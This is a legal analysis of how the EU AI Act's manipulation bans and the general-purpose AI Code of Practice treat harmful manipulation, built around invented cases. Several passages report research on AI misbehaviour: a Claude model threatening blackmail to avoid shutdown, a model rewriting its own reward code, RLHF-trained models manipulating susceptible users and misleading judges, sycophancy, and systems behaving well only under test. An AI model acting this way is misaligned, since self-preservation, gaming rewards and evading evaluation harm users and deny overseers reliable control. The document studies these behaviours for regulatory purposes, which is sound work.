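The obvious reading is that the user's aim and act count. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the AI Act applies to systems that act on their own, classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyber offence. It treats loss of control separately, as the risk that a model escapes human oversight. This fits the Code's verb "enabling", which normally implies that the model helps somebody else.

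The developer can also be the one who plans the manipulation. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "use" of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". A company that quietly trained its model to favour the company's own position on AI regulation would be using the model strategically, and the definition does not exempt the company.

It is harder to say whether the model itself can be the planner. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a Claude model a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. No user had asked for this. If the target had been a minister instead of a fictional manager, the threat would have been an attempt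 to distort the behaviour of a high-stakes decision-maker, and only the model would have planned it.

The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and power-seeking among its possible origins. A model that misleads a million users about vaccines without a human planner does not clearly meet that definition if its developer can still switch it off. If harmful manipulation required a human planner, this case could fall outside both of these compulsory risks.

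The Code's wording also supports counting direction that comes from the model itself. Appendix 1.3 lists "strategising" among the model capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, and a tendency "to manipulate or deceive" among model propensities, meaning what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. Recital (i) calls for an interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and ignoring a manipulative tendency because no human requested it would serve that aim poorly. The better view is that influence is "strategic" if it is directed at a result and adapts to its targets, whether the direction comes from a developer, a user or the model. This excludes a bias that doesn't push people toward any particular result.

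### Enabling and deploying

The two texts differ more clearly on whose act counts than on whose aim counts. The Code covers what a model makes possible, including what people do with its output, while Article 5(1)(a) covers a system that itself "deploys" a technique. The difference matters most when a system's output reaches the person it influences through another person.

| What happens | Does the system deploy a technique (Article 5)? | Does the model enable manipulation (Code)? |
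|---|---|---|
| A person drafts messages with a chatbot and sends them | Disputed | Yes |
| A person instructs a chatbot, which then talks to the targets | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot manipulates its users without instructions | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Probably, if the model can supply the strategy |

The answers in the table concern only this element. The other conditions also apply, such as significant harm under Article 5 and large populations or high-stakes decision-makers under the Code.

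### What Article 5 asks of general-purpose providers

In paragraph 40, the European Commission expects providers not to release a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, even though someone who sells a general chatbot cannot know everything customers will do with it. Its reason is that Article 5 bans placing such systems on the market as well as using them. On this view, a provider can break the law on the day of release, before anyone has misused the system.

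The provider must therefore build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as long as the measures are feasible and proportionate. For a chatbot that might manipulate people, the Commission suggests safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency, user controls and proper instructions. The provider should also exclude prohibited uses in its terms of use, and deployers should not bypass its guardrails.

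Providers must also act once they know about misuse. In paragraph 41, the Commission gives the example of a system that can recognise emotions. Employers may not use such a system on their staff except for medical or safety reasons. The provider often can't tell where a customer is using the system, so it may rely mainly on its terms and instructions. But if somebody reports a prohibited use, or the provider discovers one while checking a platform it runs, it must take appropriate measures. Any monitoring must not amount to general surveillance of its customers.

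A chatbot provider probably can't take that lighter approach and rely mostly on its terms of use. A footnote links the approach to Article 5(1)(d) to (h), the bans that depend on a very specific purpose, and manipulation is not among them. The difference makes sense because a provider can test before release whether its chatbot pressures lonely users, but it can't find out which offices will install its product. The duty to act on known misuse should still apply to manipulation. It would be strange if a provider had to respond to reports about emotion recognition but could ignore reports that customers were using its chatbot for scams.

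Gardhouse and colleagues list the ban on manipulation among the obligations of deployers and criticise it for not requiring them to anticipate new kinds of misuse. Their example is a personal adviser hijacked by an attacker. Each answer looks helpful, but over many conversations the adviser steers its user's beliefs and choices by stressing some facts and exploiting weak moments. The criticism is fair for deployers, but the ban also binds providers, who on the Commission's reading must guard against foreseeable attacks of this kind. Their more serious point is that most safeguards examine one request or one answer at a time, so a provider could install all the usual filters and still miss manipulation spread over many conversations.

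It is uncertain how far courts would enforce these expectations. Article 5(1)(a) does not explicitly require providers to install safeguards, whereas the legislature wrote a safeguards test into the 2026 bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A provider could argue that the legislature deliberately left this requirement out of Article 5(1)(a). The Commission could reply that safeguards mostly help the provider, because they are its best evidence that harm was not reasonably likely.

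### A campaign team that sends its own falsehoods

Suppose a political party's campaign team asks a general chatbot for 40 versions of a false story about a rival, each adapted to the fears of a different group of voters. The team checks the texts and sends them from its own accounts. The voters never interact with the chatbot.

The party could argue that Article 5(1)(a) does not apply, because its staff deceived the voters and the chatbot merely wrote text, as a word processor might. The word "deploys" and the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly support this argument. However, some of the Commission's own examples support the opposite view. In paragraph 68, it describes personalised manipulation as a system that "creates and tailors" highly persuasive messages, without requiring the system to deliver them. In paragraph 116, on exploiting children, it includes systems used to develop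 grooming strategies that a human offender carries out. Paragraph 72 refers to deceptive AI-generated content without distinguishing how it reaches people.

The better reading is probably that a system deploys a technique when its output contains the technique, regardless of who sends it. The chatbot chose which fear to use on which voters, and that choice makes the messages manipulative. The case would be different if a team wrote the lies itself and used the chatbot only to correct the spelling. But a court might well reject such a broad reading of a ban that carries very high fines.

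If Article 5 applies, the party is liable as the deployer. Employees who follow its procedures are not themselves deployers, and the party remains responsible if it hires an outside consultancy to operate the chatbot but stays in control. The authority must still prove distorted decisions and significant harm. Whether or not Article 5 applies, the party may have broken other rules. EU law on political advertising allows online targeting only with personal data that the voters themselves provided, and only with their explicit consent (paragraph 142).

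The chatbot's provider is not liable just because its product wrote the messages. It would be at risk of liability if such direct use was reasonably likely and it had neglected feasible safeguards, or if it learned what the party was doing and let it continue. A provider whose chatbot normally refuses such requests, and which closes abusive accounts, has a good defence even though some campaigns will get past the refusals by calling the story fiction.

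This is the easiest of the cases for the developer of the underlying model, if it has signed the Code. The plan is the user's, the model enables it, and the means are deception and personalised targeting. The developer must therefore include this kind of scenario in its assessment, regardless of who sends the messages. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires testers to be as skilled as the relevant wrongdoers, so they would have to try the "fiction" trick and better ones. The suggested methods of monitoring after release include collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions. A report about the party could lead the provider to close an account under Article 5 and the developer to revise its risk estimate under the Code. At the large AI companies, the provider and the developer are often the same firm.

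### A chatbot that learned to manipulate

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This rewards whatever people rate highly, which is usually a good answer but can be a flattering or misleading one. Paragraph 69 of the Guidelines mentions this possibility. One of the papers that the Commission cites there, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), is only indirect evidence, because it studied a model that cheated a scoring program, not one that manipulated people. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, which shows that cheating can spread from easy cases to more serious ones.

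*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to the legal problem. The researchers trained fairly small language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate users without being told to. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

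Those users were simulated, which limits what the experiment can show about real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used human judges, who had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but better at persuading the judges that its answers were correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming.

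A milder case occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its usual tests had shown good results, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

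Ordinary training methods can therefore produce unintended manipulation, but none of this work shows how common it is in current products or that it has caused significant harm. Flattery alone also falls short of a prohibited technique under Article 5.

The provider that trained the chatbot is the party most likely to be liable under Article 5. Its best defence is the exception in paragraph 69 for "merely incidental" manipulation, which applies if the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Both conditions would be hard to meet. A habit is hard to call incidental if training reinforced it because it raised ratings. And after the published experiments and OpenAI's public account, a provider that trains on user approval cannot easily claim that the result was unforeseeable.

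An online pharmacy that uses the chatbot to answer customers' questions is a deployer, and has its own responsibility. It had no part in the training and may have been unable to notice the problem at first. Its legal position worsens once customers complain, because the Commission expects compliance, monitoring and updates throughout a system's life. If the pharmacy had trained the chatbot further on its own customers' ratings and offered it under its own name, it would be the provider of that system and the party best placed to prevent the harm.

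A signatory has to look for such habits because the Code's evaluations cover propensities as well as capabilities. A model that picks out the people who will respond to manipulation, and behaves well with the others, is following a strategy in any useful sense of the word, although the signatory might object that the chatbot was pursuing good ratings and had no plan to distort anyone's beliefs. The small proportion does not make the risk negligible, because 2% of 100 million users is 2 million people.

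The small proportion does make the habit hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is about a 36% chance that a random panel of 50 testers will include none of them, and a single bad conversation among 50 might look like a fluke. A signatory that takes this seriously would test the model with real or simulated users who are credulous, isolated or in distress, and compare how it treats them with how it treats everyone else.

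### An assistant designed for dependence

Suppose now that a company plans to make its users feel unable to do without its assistant. It gives the assistant a warm personality, has it tell users that it missed them, and instructs it to suggest that their friends and relatives don't understand them as well as it does.

The warm personality alone is lawful. In paragraph 134, the European Commission allows a companion to be human-like and read emotions in order to be more engaging, provided that it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. In paragraph 88, the Commission gives an example of psychological harm under Article 5(1)(a), in which a companion uses similar features to make people emotionally dependent, possibly leading to outcomes such as suicidal behaviour. The two examples differ in what the company does with the features and what is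 likely to happen to the users.

Evidence of the company's aim makes the authority's case easier to prove. Paragraph 82 gives a system that exploits emotional dependency in advertising as an example of one with the *objective* of distorting behaviour, because the exploitation is "objectively a design feature". An internal memo about increasing emotional reliance would be strong evidence of that objective. The authority would then need less evidence of how often the design worked, though it would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely. Under paragraph 84, the harm can count even if addiction-like behaviour takes months to cause it.

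The company is liable as the provider, and also as a deployer if it runs the service itself. A mobile operator that bundles the assistant with its contracts could be a deployer if it takes responsibility for how the assistant is used. If the company aims the design at children, Article 5(1)(b) applies instead. In paragraph 116, the Commission contrasts "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" with legitimate attempts to keep young users engaged.

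The Code matters here only if a signatory made the underlying model. If the signatory also made the assistant, the definition fits fairly well, because the company has a strategy, changes people's behaviour and may have millions of users, and the assistant adapts its appeals to each of them. The word "enabling" fits less well, because the company is exploiting its own model, not helping anyone else. A signatory might therefore prefer to treat dependence as a risk to public mental health, which Appendix 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists as an example of a risk to consider. That would make dependence easier to drop from the assessment, since of the two risks only manipulation is compulsory, so a cautious signatory would assess it under both headings.

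Other parts of the Code would make the plan harder to hide. Before release, the signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes how the company intends the model to behave and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The AI Office, which also enforces Article 5 against the company, would then see instructions to discourage users from seeing their friends. If the company learns that its model was involved in a user's death, it must send an initial report within 10 days. The limit is 15 days if the model was involved in serious harm to mental health, or if its involvement led to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which plausibly include Article 5.

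If a start-up had built the assistant on a signatory's model, the start-up would be liable as the provider, and the signatory would still have to take such apps into account when evaluating the model.

### Good behaviour only under test

All of these assessments depend on a system behaving in testing as it does in use. In paragraph 73, the Commission gives the example of a system that behaves well only under evaluation, citing *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues. In one anecdote, a researcher ran simple self-copying programs in a separate test environment and removed those that copied themselves too fast. The survivors evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. These programs had no intentions, so the anecdote supports the Commission's view that deception doesn't require a human, or even a mind, behind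 it.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can seem to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. A provider accused under Article 5 may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm because its chatbot passed every test. That defence is weaker now that the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour is well known, unless the provider also checked how the chatbot behaved with real users.

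The Code places such behaviour mainly under loss of control, because a model that conceals its capabilities from testers is evading human oversight. The same behaviour can also distort the assessment of harmful manipulation, since a model that underperforms on a persuasion test will look less dangerous than it is. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception in all evaluations for a full risk assessment. Signatories must address a misleading test result whether or not any user has been harmed.

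## Beliefs, decisions, numbers of people and harm

Suppose a chatbot uses invented evidence to convince a man that officials in his country forge election results. He tells nobody, and he votes as he always has. Under the Code, the change in his beliefs could be a distortion even though his behaviour stayed the same, but one ordinary voter is far too few. Under Article 5(1)(a), one person is enough, but the chatbot must change his behaviour, and somebody must suffer, or be reasonably likely to suffer, significant harm.

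### Changed beliefs and changed decisions

In its Guidelines, the European Commission writes that subliminal techniques can affect how people form values and opinions (paragraph 65) and that appreciable impairment includes distortion "in relation to opinion- and belief-formation" (paragraph 78). It also gives the example of a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremist views and violence (paragraph 112). These passages could suggest that changing someone's opinion is enough for the Article 5 ban to apply.

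A changed belief alone probably doesn't count as a decision under Article 5. Beliefs matter under the article because people act on them, so a technique that corrupts how someone forms beliefs also impairs their ability to decide. But the article separately requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, and that requirement would add nothing if the new belief counted as the decision. The best counterargument is that the Commission lists freedom of thought among the rights the prohibitions should uphold, and this freedom concerns what people think whether or not they act. Still, an aim of the law can't replace one of its conditions, especially in a ban that the Commission wants authorities to read narrowly.

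The gap is smaller in practice than the wording suggests, because sharing a false story or cancelling a vaccination counts as behaviour. The Commission also accepts effects that are only likely, so an authority could act against a system that gives people a false belief they will soon rely on, such as the wrong date for an election. The authority would have a much weaker case against a chatbot that makes people think badly of a foreign country they will never visit.

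A changed vote meets this part of the test, because voting for someone else and staying at home are both decisions. In paragraph 136, the Commission says that Article 5 protects people's behaviour in many settings outside commerce, whereas EU consumer law covers only decisions about transactions. A changed vote would be difficult to prove because ballots are secret, so an authority would have to rely on surveys, experiments and the company's own data.

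In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and behaviour separately. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their position on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Participants then rated their position again and chose whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour.

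An evaluator working under the Code could use either result, but an authority applying Article 5 would need evidence about behaviour. Counting the model's manipulative tactics would not provide that evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used them did not consistently predict whether it influenced people. They also found significant differences between the three countries, none of which is in the EU, so a signatory can't assume that such results hold for voters in Poland.

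### How many people make a "large population"?

The Code does not define "large" or "high-stakes". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act institutionalises uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. These two undefined terms are further examples of that flexibility. The AI Office may eventually provide more precise figures. In a contract notice for technical assistance on AI safety, it asked contractors to produce risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds" for several risks, including harmful manipulation.

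A company could use the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide whether a manipulation campaign is large, but a campaign aimed at every voter in Poland would fall below it. Germany, France, Italy and Spain are the only EU countries with that many inhabitants. The Act also uses the threshold to determine which companies owe extra duties, not how many people must be manipulated before it matters.

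Measuring the targets as a share of the relevant public works better than counting them. For example, 200,000 people are about a third of Malta's population but less than 0.05% of the EU's. However, a share alone would wrongly count a village of 300 as a large population if somebody lied to everyone in it.

The most convincing reading is that a population is large if distorting its beliefs or behaviour could have the significant, far-reaching effects required by the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). In recital (i) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to resolve doubts about the list of risks in light of that definition and the probability and severity of harm. The village would not qualify, but twenty thousand voters in the districts that will decide a national election might, and so might the depositors of a medium-sized bank whose collapse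 would spread to other banks.

This reading fits how specialists have understood the risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks can support compliance with the Code, summarised harmful manipulation as large-scale deception, political interference and social destabilisation. The last two are effects on a society and don't depend on any particular number of targets.

The drawback is that a company has to estimate the damage before it knows whether the population counts as large, and two companies could reasonably disagree. Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact on the "Union market", which could exclude most elections if the term covered only economic effects. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* rejects that narrow meaning because fundamental rights are, it argues, part of how EU law constructs the market. The broader meaning also fits the Code,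 since its drafters would probably not have mentioned democratic processes if elections could never qualify.

### Which decisions are "high-stakes"?

Akbulut and colleagues call policy, finance and health high-stakes domains, although their participants were ordinary members of the public. If the Code used "high-stakes" the same way, a patient choosing between two treatments would be a high-stakes decision-maker. Nearly everybody makes such choices at some point, so the Code's condition on who is targeted would exclude almost no one.

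It makes more sense to look at the decision's consequences for other people and, as with "large", ask whether they could be systemic than to use a list of important offices. A list would be easier to apply, but it would include a minister deciding where to go on holiday and leave out a junior official who can close a border crossing. Misleading a judge in a custody case would not normally create a systemic risk, however much the ruling matters to the family, but misleading a judge who is about to rule on whether a national election was valid could well do so.

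### Protected characteristics and vulnerabilities

The Code's protected characteristics only partly overlap with the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). The Code does not list these characteristics, so the middle column of this table relies on EU equality law.

| Characteristic | Usually protected by EU equality law? | Covered by Article 5(1)(b)? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, at any age | Mainly children and older people |
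| Disability | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnic origin or religion | Yes | For minorities, as a social situation |
| Sex or sexual orientation | Yes | Not by itself |
| Extreme poverty or over-indebtedness | No | Yes |
| Loneliness | No | No |

The lists also have different purposes. Equality law protects a healthy man of 40 against discrimination based on his sex or age, although neither makes him easy to manipulate. Article 5(1)(b) concerns people who are less able to recognise or resist exploitation, and the European Commission requires in paragraph 102 that this reduced ability result from belonging to one of the listed groups.

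Suppose a campaign targets Muslim voters and falsely tells them that their polling station has moved. This is exploitation based on religion, as in the Code's example. Article 5(1)(b) fits less well, because a false address would mislead almost anybody, whatever their religion. An authority would do better to treat the message as a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a), which also covers manipulation of groups that Article 5(1)(b) does not list.

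In the reverse case, a lender's chatbot pressures over-indebted people into worse loans. Article 5(1)(b) can cover this, but debt is not usually a protected characteristic. The chatbot could still fall under the Code's general definition if it targeted enough people, because the Code mentions protected characteristics only as an example of what might be at stake.

### What counts as significant harm

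The European Commission explains what it means by significant harm in paragraphs 86 to 93 of the Guidelines. Physical harm includes death, injury and damage to property. Psychological harm often builds up slowly and is harder to measure. Financial and economic harm includes lost money and exclusion from financial services. Harms can also combine, as when an addictive app makes someone anxious and the anxiety keeps them awake. The Commission wants authorities to consider such effects together.

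Whether the harm is significant depends on its severity and context, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort will normally fall below the threshold. Brief, reversible effects might exceed it if they happen often enough, and harm that an adult could tolerate may be significant for a child.

The Commission's remarks about numbers are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 92 makes the number of people relevant, but under paragraph 91 the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". If every victim's harm must already be significant, further victims can't turn a lawful practice into a prohibited one. The two paragraphs would be consistent if each victim had to suffer some material harm and the number of victims could make that harm significant. That would be a sensible test, but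 it requires ignoring the words "and significant" in paragraph 91.

The Commission also refers to harm beyond the individual. It says that physical, psychological and financial harms may combine with "broader societal harms" (paragraph 86) and that authorities should consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" (paragraph 93). An authority can certainly use these passages to argue that a case is especially serious when individuals have suffered significant harm, but it is much less clear that it can use them when no individual has.

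Experiments will rarely show whether harm is significant. Akbulut and colleagues chose outcomes that fall short of significant harm because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. Article 5 defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues write that the Code does too, but this is incorrect because damage to democracy and rights is only a possible consequence under the Code.

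The legal test can't treat manipulation as significant harm in itself, because every case of manipulation would then meet the harm condition and the legislature would have had no reason to include it. The view is still attractive as an ethical position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many ethicists regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful because it takes away people's control over their own decisions, and Akbulut and colleagues also treat it as a harm regardless of its results.

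### A scam and an election

The following examples and their figures are invented. The third is meant to separate the question of scale from the special features of elections.

| Invented case | People affected | Effect on each | Overall effect | Article 5 ban | Harmful manipulation under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam chatbot | 50 | EUR 20,000 lost | EUR 1 million lost | Yes | No |
| Campaign with false messages | 40 million reached | 0.5% change their vote | A different winner | Probably not | Yes |
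| Small deceptive charges | 10 million | EUR 30 lost | EUR 300 million lost | Probably not | Probably |

In the scam, a chatbot imitates the voices of relatives and persuades 50 people to transfer EUR 20,000 each. The technique is deceptive, and the victims would not otherwise have sent the money. Losing EUR 20,000 is a significant harm for almost anybody, and one such victim would be enough for Article 5(1)(a). If the scammers choose older people and exploit their reduced cognitive capacities, Article 5(1)(b) would fit better.

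Fifty private individuals are not a large population on any sensible reading, so this scam alone is not harmful manipulation under the Code. The developer of the underlying model should still be concerned, because 1,000 gangs using the same model in the same way would take EUR 1 billion from 50,000 people. It is unclear whether that would be one strategic distortion of a large population or 1,000 small ones, since the gangs would use the same model but act separately. A signatory can avoid the question by assessing large-scale fraud as a separate risk, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists economic security among the areas that companies must consider.

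In the election, a campaign's chatbot reaches 40 million voters with false stories adapted to each of them. It changes 0.5% of their votes, 200,000 in all, and its candidate wins by 150,000. Without the chatbot, the rival would have won, by a margin that depends on what those 200,000 people would otherwise have done. If they would have stayed at home, the rival would have won by 50,000. If they would have voted for the rival, the margin would have been 250,000, because each switched vote takes one from the rival and adds one to the other candidate. Just over 125,000 switched votes, about 0.3% of the people reached, would then have been enough to change the result.

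The campaign closely fits the Code's definition because it has a strategy, uses deception and personalised targeting, and aims at most of a country's voters. The 45-million threshold would exclude it, which is another reason not to borrow that number. The definition refers to *targeting* large populations, so it does not matter that 99.5% of these voters were unmoved.

The small proportion does matter under Article 5, because the average voter's decision stayed the same. An authority could rely on the Commission's exception for personalised manipulation and look at specific individuals, but it would struggle to identify those whose votes changed. Even a randomised trial would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. If the authority did prove that the chatbot had changed 200,000 votes, it would still have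 to show significant harm, and those voters lost no money and suffered no injury.

A per-person threshold misses such effects because it counts each person's harm as zero if it falls below the minimum, even when 10 million people are harmed. The small charges in the table could therefore escape Article 5 although they take 300 times as much money as the scam. In an election, even adding up the individual effects would understate the damage, because one changed vote makes hardly any difference until there are enough of them to change the government. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* treats such collective harms, which exceed the sum of the effects on individuals, as a defining feature of systemic risk.

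There is a good reason to keep requiring some minimum harm to each person. Much advertising has tiny effects on millions of people, and some of it is slightly misleading. If authorities could add those effects together, a large part of ordinary marketing might face a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Consumer law can deal with the EUR 30 charges because it has no threshold of significant harm. The gap is more serious for elections because a refund cannot remedy a changed vote.

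### Can damage to an election be significant harm?

Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and an electorate is a group. The article does not limit the harm to health or money. Recital 29 mentions physical health, psychological health and financial interests, but introduces them with "in particular", so the list is open. The AI Act also names democracy among the values it protects. In discussing false information that a system produces by accident, the European Commission includes elections among the sensitive contexts in which "serious harmful consequences are likely to occur" (paragraph 73).

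The Commission's sources support this side too. Its criteria of significance draw on two Court of Justice judgments, *Waddenvereniging* and *Sweetman*, which concern damage to protected natural sites. In such cases, nobody has to show that a particular person lost anything, because the law protects the site itself. One could say the same of an election. Damage to an election might also be hard to reverse, since a government that won through deception can stay in office for years and pass laws that outlast it.

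However, the Commission describes significant harm as adverse effects on health or on financial and economic interests, and a distorted election result fits neither category. Its references to societal harm assume that individuals have suffered as well. In paragraph 120, for example, the exploitation of poor people leads first to their financial exclusion and then to greater inequality. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise says both bans aim to preserve individuals' ability to make autonomous decisions, which suggests that the bans protect people more than institutions.

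It is also hard to say which group was harmed. The winner's supporters got the result they wanted, and the loser's supporters face a government they oppose, as they would after losing an honest election. The best reply is that everyone lost a fair procedure, including those who like the result. This explains persuasively what went wrong, but it stretches the idea of significant harm to a group far beyond the Commission's examples.

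Annex III of the AI Act also gives a reason to think that changing an election result is not significant harm in itself. It classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, so companies may offer them if they meet certain requirements. Many of these permitted systems would come close to being banned if changing a result were enough to count as significant harm. This argument is limited, however, because a system can influence voters honestly, and the high-risk classification does not exempt one that deceives them from the ban.

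Under the current Guidelines, damage to an election is probably not enough to trigger the ban without significant harm to individuals. An authority would have a better case if the same campaign had also incited attacks on election workers, because it could then cite physical harm and treat the damage to democracy as making that harm worse. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) criticises the ban for its strict requirements on harm and causation, and finds that the Guidelines offer little clarification. The criticism is fair about harm but slightly overstates the causation requirement, since it refers to a "direct" causal link, whereas the Commission asks for a plausible one. The open wording of Article 5 would still allow the Court of Justice to take a broader view of harm.

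### A companion that users depend on

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two million adults use a companion chatbot designed to keep them talking. It tells them that their friends don't care about them. Most users ignore this, but 20,000 become so dependent that they lose sleep, neglect their work and stop seeing other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs.

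Under Article 5, the chatbot must change the user's behaviour, for example by leading her to stop seeing her friends or to talk to it until four in the morning because she can't bring herself to leave. Her believing that her friends don't care is not enough. A few late nights would probably not be significant harm, but months of insomnia and isolation could be, since the European Commission considers how long harm lasts and how different harms combine. An authority would not need all 20,000 cases. One seriously affected user could be enough if the authority could prove that the chatbot's techniques caused the harm.

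The Commission weighs harm against benefit in its stop-smoking example, where better health outweighs temporary discomfort. But the same person experiences both, so the provider can't use the example to argue that one user's breakdown is outweighed because 99% of users are fine and many feel less lonely.

Under the Code, two million users could be a large population, and false beliefs about their friends would count before anyone's behaviour changed. Whether the effects would be systemic is less certain. Twenty thousand people with serious psychological problems would be a public health matter, which Article 3(65) covers, so a signatory should include such companions in its scenarios. A similar app with 500 users would not have the scale the Code requires but could still breach Article 5.

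### A deceived central banker

Finally, suppose someone uses a model to study a central banker's speeches, imitate the style of her closest adviser and send her a convincing but false analysis of inflation. She believes it and casts the deciding vote for an interest rate that is 0.25 percentage points too high. This case is also invented.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* clearly covers this case. One person is enough if her decision has such wide consequences, and the model enables both deception and personalised targeting. The Code also lists "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events have a disproportionate effect, among the features that contribute to systemic risk. It would still apply if her colleagues outvoted her, because the deception would already have distorted her beliefs.

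Article 5 can also apply when only one person is deceived, and its requirement of a decision is met because the banker would otherwise have voted differently. An authority would have to consider her individually, since it would make little sense to ask how an average person would have reacted to a message written for one economist. It is harder to establish who suffered significant harm. The banker herself may have lost nothing, so the authority must look for harm to "another person or group of persons", such as people with variable-rate mortgages.

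If banks pass on the whole increase, a household that owes EUR 200,000 pays about EUR 500 more per year. Across a million such households, the cost is about EUR 500 million per year. Many families would barely notice EUR 500, and for them the harm probably falls below the threshold. For a family already close to losing its home, the harm could be significant. The authority would have to find such people and show that their losses were foreseeable and resulted from this vote rather than from other changes in the economy. It would have a much easier case if the false analysis had led the banker to close a healthy bank and its customers had lost their savings.

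## Do the Guidelines on Article 5 settle what the Code means?

The Code defines harmful manipulation in three sentences, while the Guidelines cover the two manipulation bans in about thirty pages. A company that has signed the Code might well prefer to work from the Guidelines, because they give worked examples and would leave it much less to assess. It would not have to assess honest mass persuasion, or campaigns that change people's beliefs but not their decisions. It probably would not have to assess an election swung by false messages either, because no single voter suffers significant harm.

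The legal argument for doing this is short:

1. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act.
2. The Guidelines are AI Office guidance on the AI Act.
3. The Guidelines explain what harmful manipulation means.
4. The Code uses the phrase for the same thing.
5. The Code's term therefore means what the Guidelines say it means.

The argument fails, mainly because the two texts use the phrase for different things, although some of its premises are sound.

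### What signatories agreed to

At the end of recital (i) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories recognise that they must read the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". In EU legislation, recitals explain the operative provisions and cannot override them. But the Code is not legislation, and a company that signed it can hardly claim that it never accepted this sentence.

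It is less clear how much the sentence requires. Reading a text in accordance with guidance means at least not contradicting that guidance. In the Guidelines, the Commission only explains that Article 5 does not ban lawful persuasion, so a signatory that measures how well its model persuades people honestly does not contradict the Guidelines.

The argument works only under a stronger meaning, in which signatories adopt the guidance's definitions. Recital (i) rules that out for at least one term, because under it signatories must give every term in the Code's glossary the meaning set out there. A single scam call imitating a grandson's voice is deceptive under the Guidelines but not under the glossary, which requires systematic behaviour.

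### Commission guidelines as AI Office guidance

The Commission issued the Guidelines in its own name, under Article 96(1)(b) of the AI Act. Whether the Commission or the AI Office issued them matters little if the two are legally the same. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission (reproduced alongside *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

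The better view is that the Guidelines count as AI Office guidance, though a company could object that this rule covers references "in this Regulation" and the Code is a separate document. The Code also refers to both the Commission and the AI Office, as does the amended *Article 56*, under which the Commission assesses codes and the AI Office may invite providers to adhere to them. The Office also publishes its own guidance, such as the list of frequently asked questions described in the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. But limiting recital (i) to such documents would give an informal list of answers more influence than guidelines the Commission formally adopted.

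The Guidelines carry limited weight because they are non-binding, and in paragraph 7 the European Commission calls its examples "merely indicative". In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment, so the Guidelines may constrain the AI Office more than they constrain a court. A signatory of the Code could try to rely on that case law, but only where the Guidelines address its situation. Paragraph 4 describes them as practical help for authorities and for "providers and deployers of AI systems", and does not mention providers of models.

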